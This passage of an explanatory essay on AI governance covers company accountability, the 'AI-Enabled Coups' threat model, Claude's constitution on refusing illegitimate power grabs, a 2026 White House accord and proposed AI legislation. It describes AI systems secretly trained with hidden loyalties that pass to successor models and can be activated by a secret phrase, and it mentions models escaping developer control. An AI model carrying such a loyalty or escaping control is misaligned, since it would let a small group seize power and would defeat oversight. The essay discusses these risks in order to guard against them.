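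Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company needs to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and some of its secrets would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has since signed a new but narrow agreement with METR.

But even if the dismissals were justified, they can discourage other employees from talking. Employees who do not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal will probably have fewer conversations. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it does not clearly protect talking to a private evaluator. An independent body that could examine the evidence in such cases would help employees, and it would also let an honest company show that it had acted fairly.

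### Could the AI refuse?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. AI could make the group less dependent on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help, in three ways:

- **Loyal replacements.** A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey the leader, including when the orders are illegal.
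- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone trains an AI to serve one person secretly while it appears to behave normally. If that AI helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on. The armed forces might then adopt it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and nobody outside the group can match it or even knows what it can do.

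They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, test it for hidden loyalties, and guard against tampering by their own senior staff. They also recommend giving several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities, and setting rules that require AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law instead of one person's orders. A test may miss a hidden loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase, so inspectors would also need records of how the developer trained the model.

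Anthropic has adopted part of this approach in Claude's constitution, which asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the people involved are using a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping one group gain extreme power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

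Unlike a court or a board, this safeguard would not weaken relative to the company as AI improves, because an AI that reliably refused to be misused would be at least as capable as the AI the company wanted to misuse. It could still restrain the company after everyone else had lost the ability to.

People at Anthropic who wanted to seize power might not need to persuade Claude to help, because they could try to train a version that would. Anthropic writes Claude's constitution and trains Claude to follow it, so it could change both. It also trains some specialised models that the constitution does not cover. And it asks Claude not to resist if the company legitimately decides to correct, retrain or shut down a model. There is a good reason for this request, since nobody can yet verify an AI's values, and an AI with bad values that could block retraining would be very dangerous.

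Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from misusing Claude. Outsiders could trust these mechanisms more if no small group could change the training alone, and if evaluators could confirm that all of the company's powerful models, including unreleased ones, were trained to refuse such misuse. The access given to METR, an outside evaluator, could be a start, although Anthropic withholds its models' architecture.

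### What the law adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

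The Accord creates no legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. But it gave OpenAI a reason to admit its four assessors, since the company cited the Accord when it announced them.

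Amodei proposed something stronger on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or accredited outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release under clear procedures.
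3. Developers admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the authorities can extend the wait.
5. Models must meet safety and security standards that rise with their abilities, or the authorities can stop their training or use.

The waiting period bears most directly on the commitment problem, because it would take effect before anyone had a decisive lead. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, a follower three months behind fell three generations back. If every developer had to wait 90 days between generations, that follower would never be more than one generation behind. A foreign project that ignored the rule could still catch up with or overtake everyone. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own and has delayed the main training of its next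 model by at least six weeks.

A bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was weaker than these principles. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the version that leaked in October. Under it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other part of the government could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting an agency block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

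Mowshowitz argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic put its business interests and its fear of the government ahead of safety. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks the bill is reasonable but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already in the House of Representatives. Bullock sees one good reason for the bill's weaker powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic's fear had some basis, since the government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

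Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz, who prints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied. Six weeks later, Amodei called for federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and for companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules.

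The leaked bill also has a gap that its critics said less about. The judge can suspend a model only to prevent a risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that obeyed its developer perfectly while helping a chief executive or a president take power might involve none of these, in which case the judge could not suspend it under the bill.
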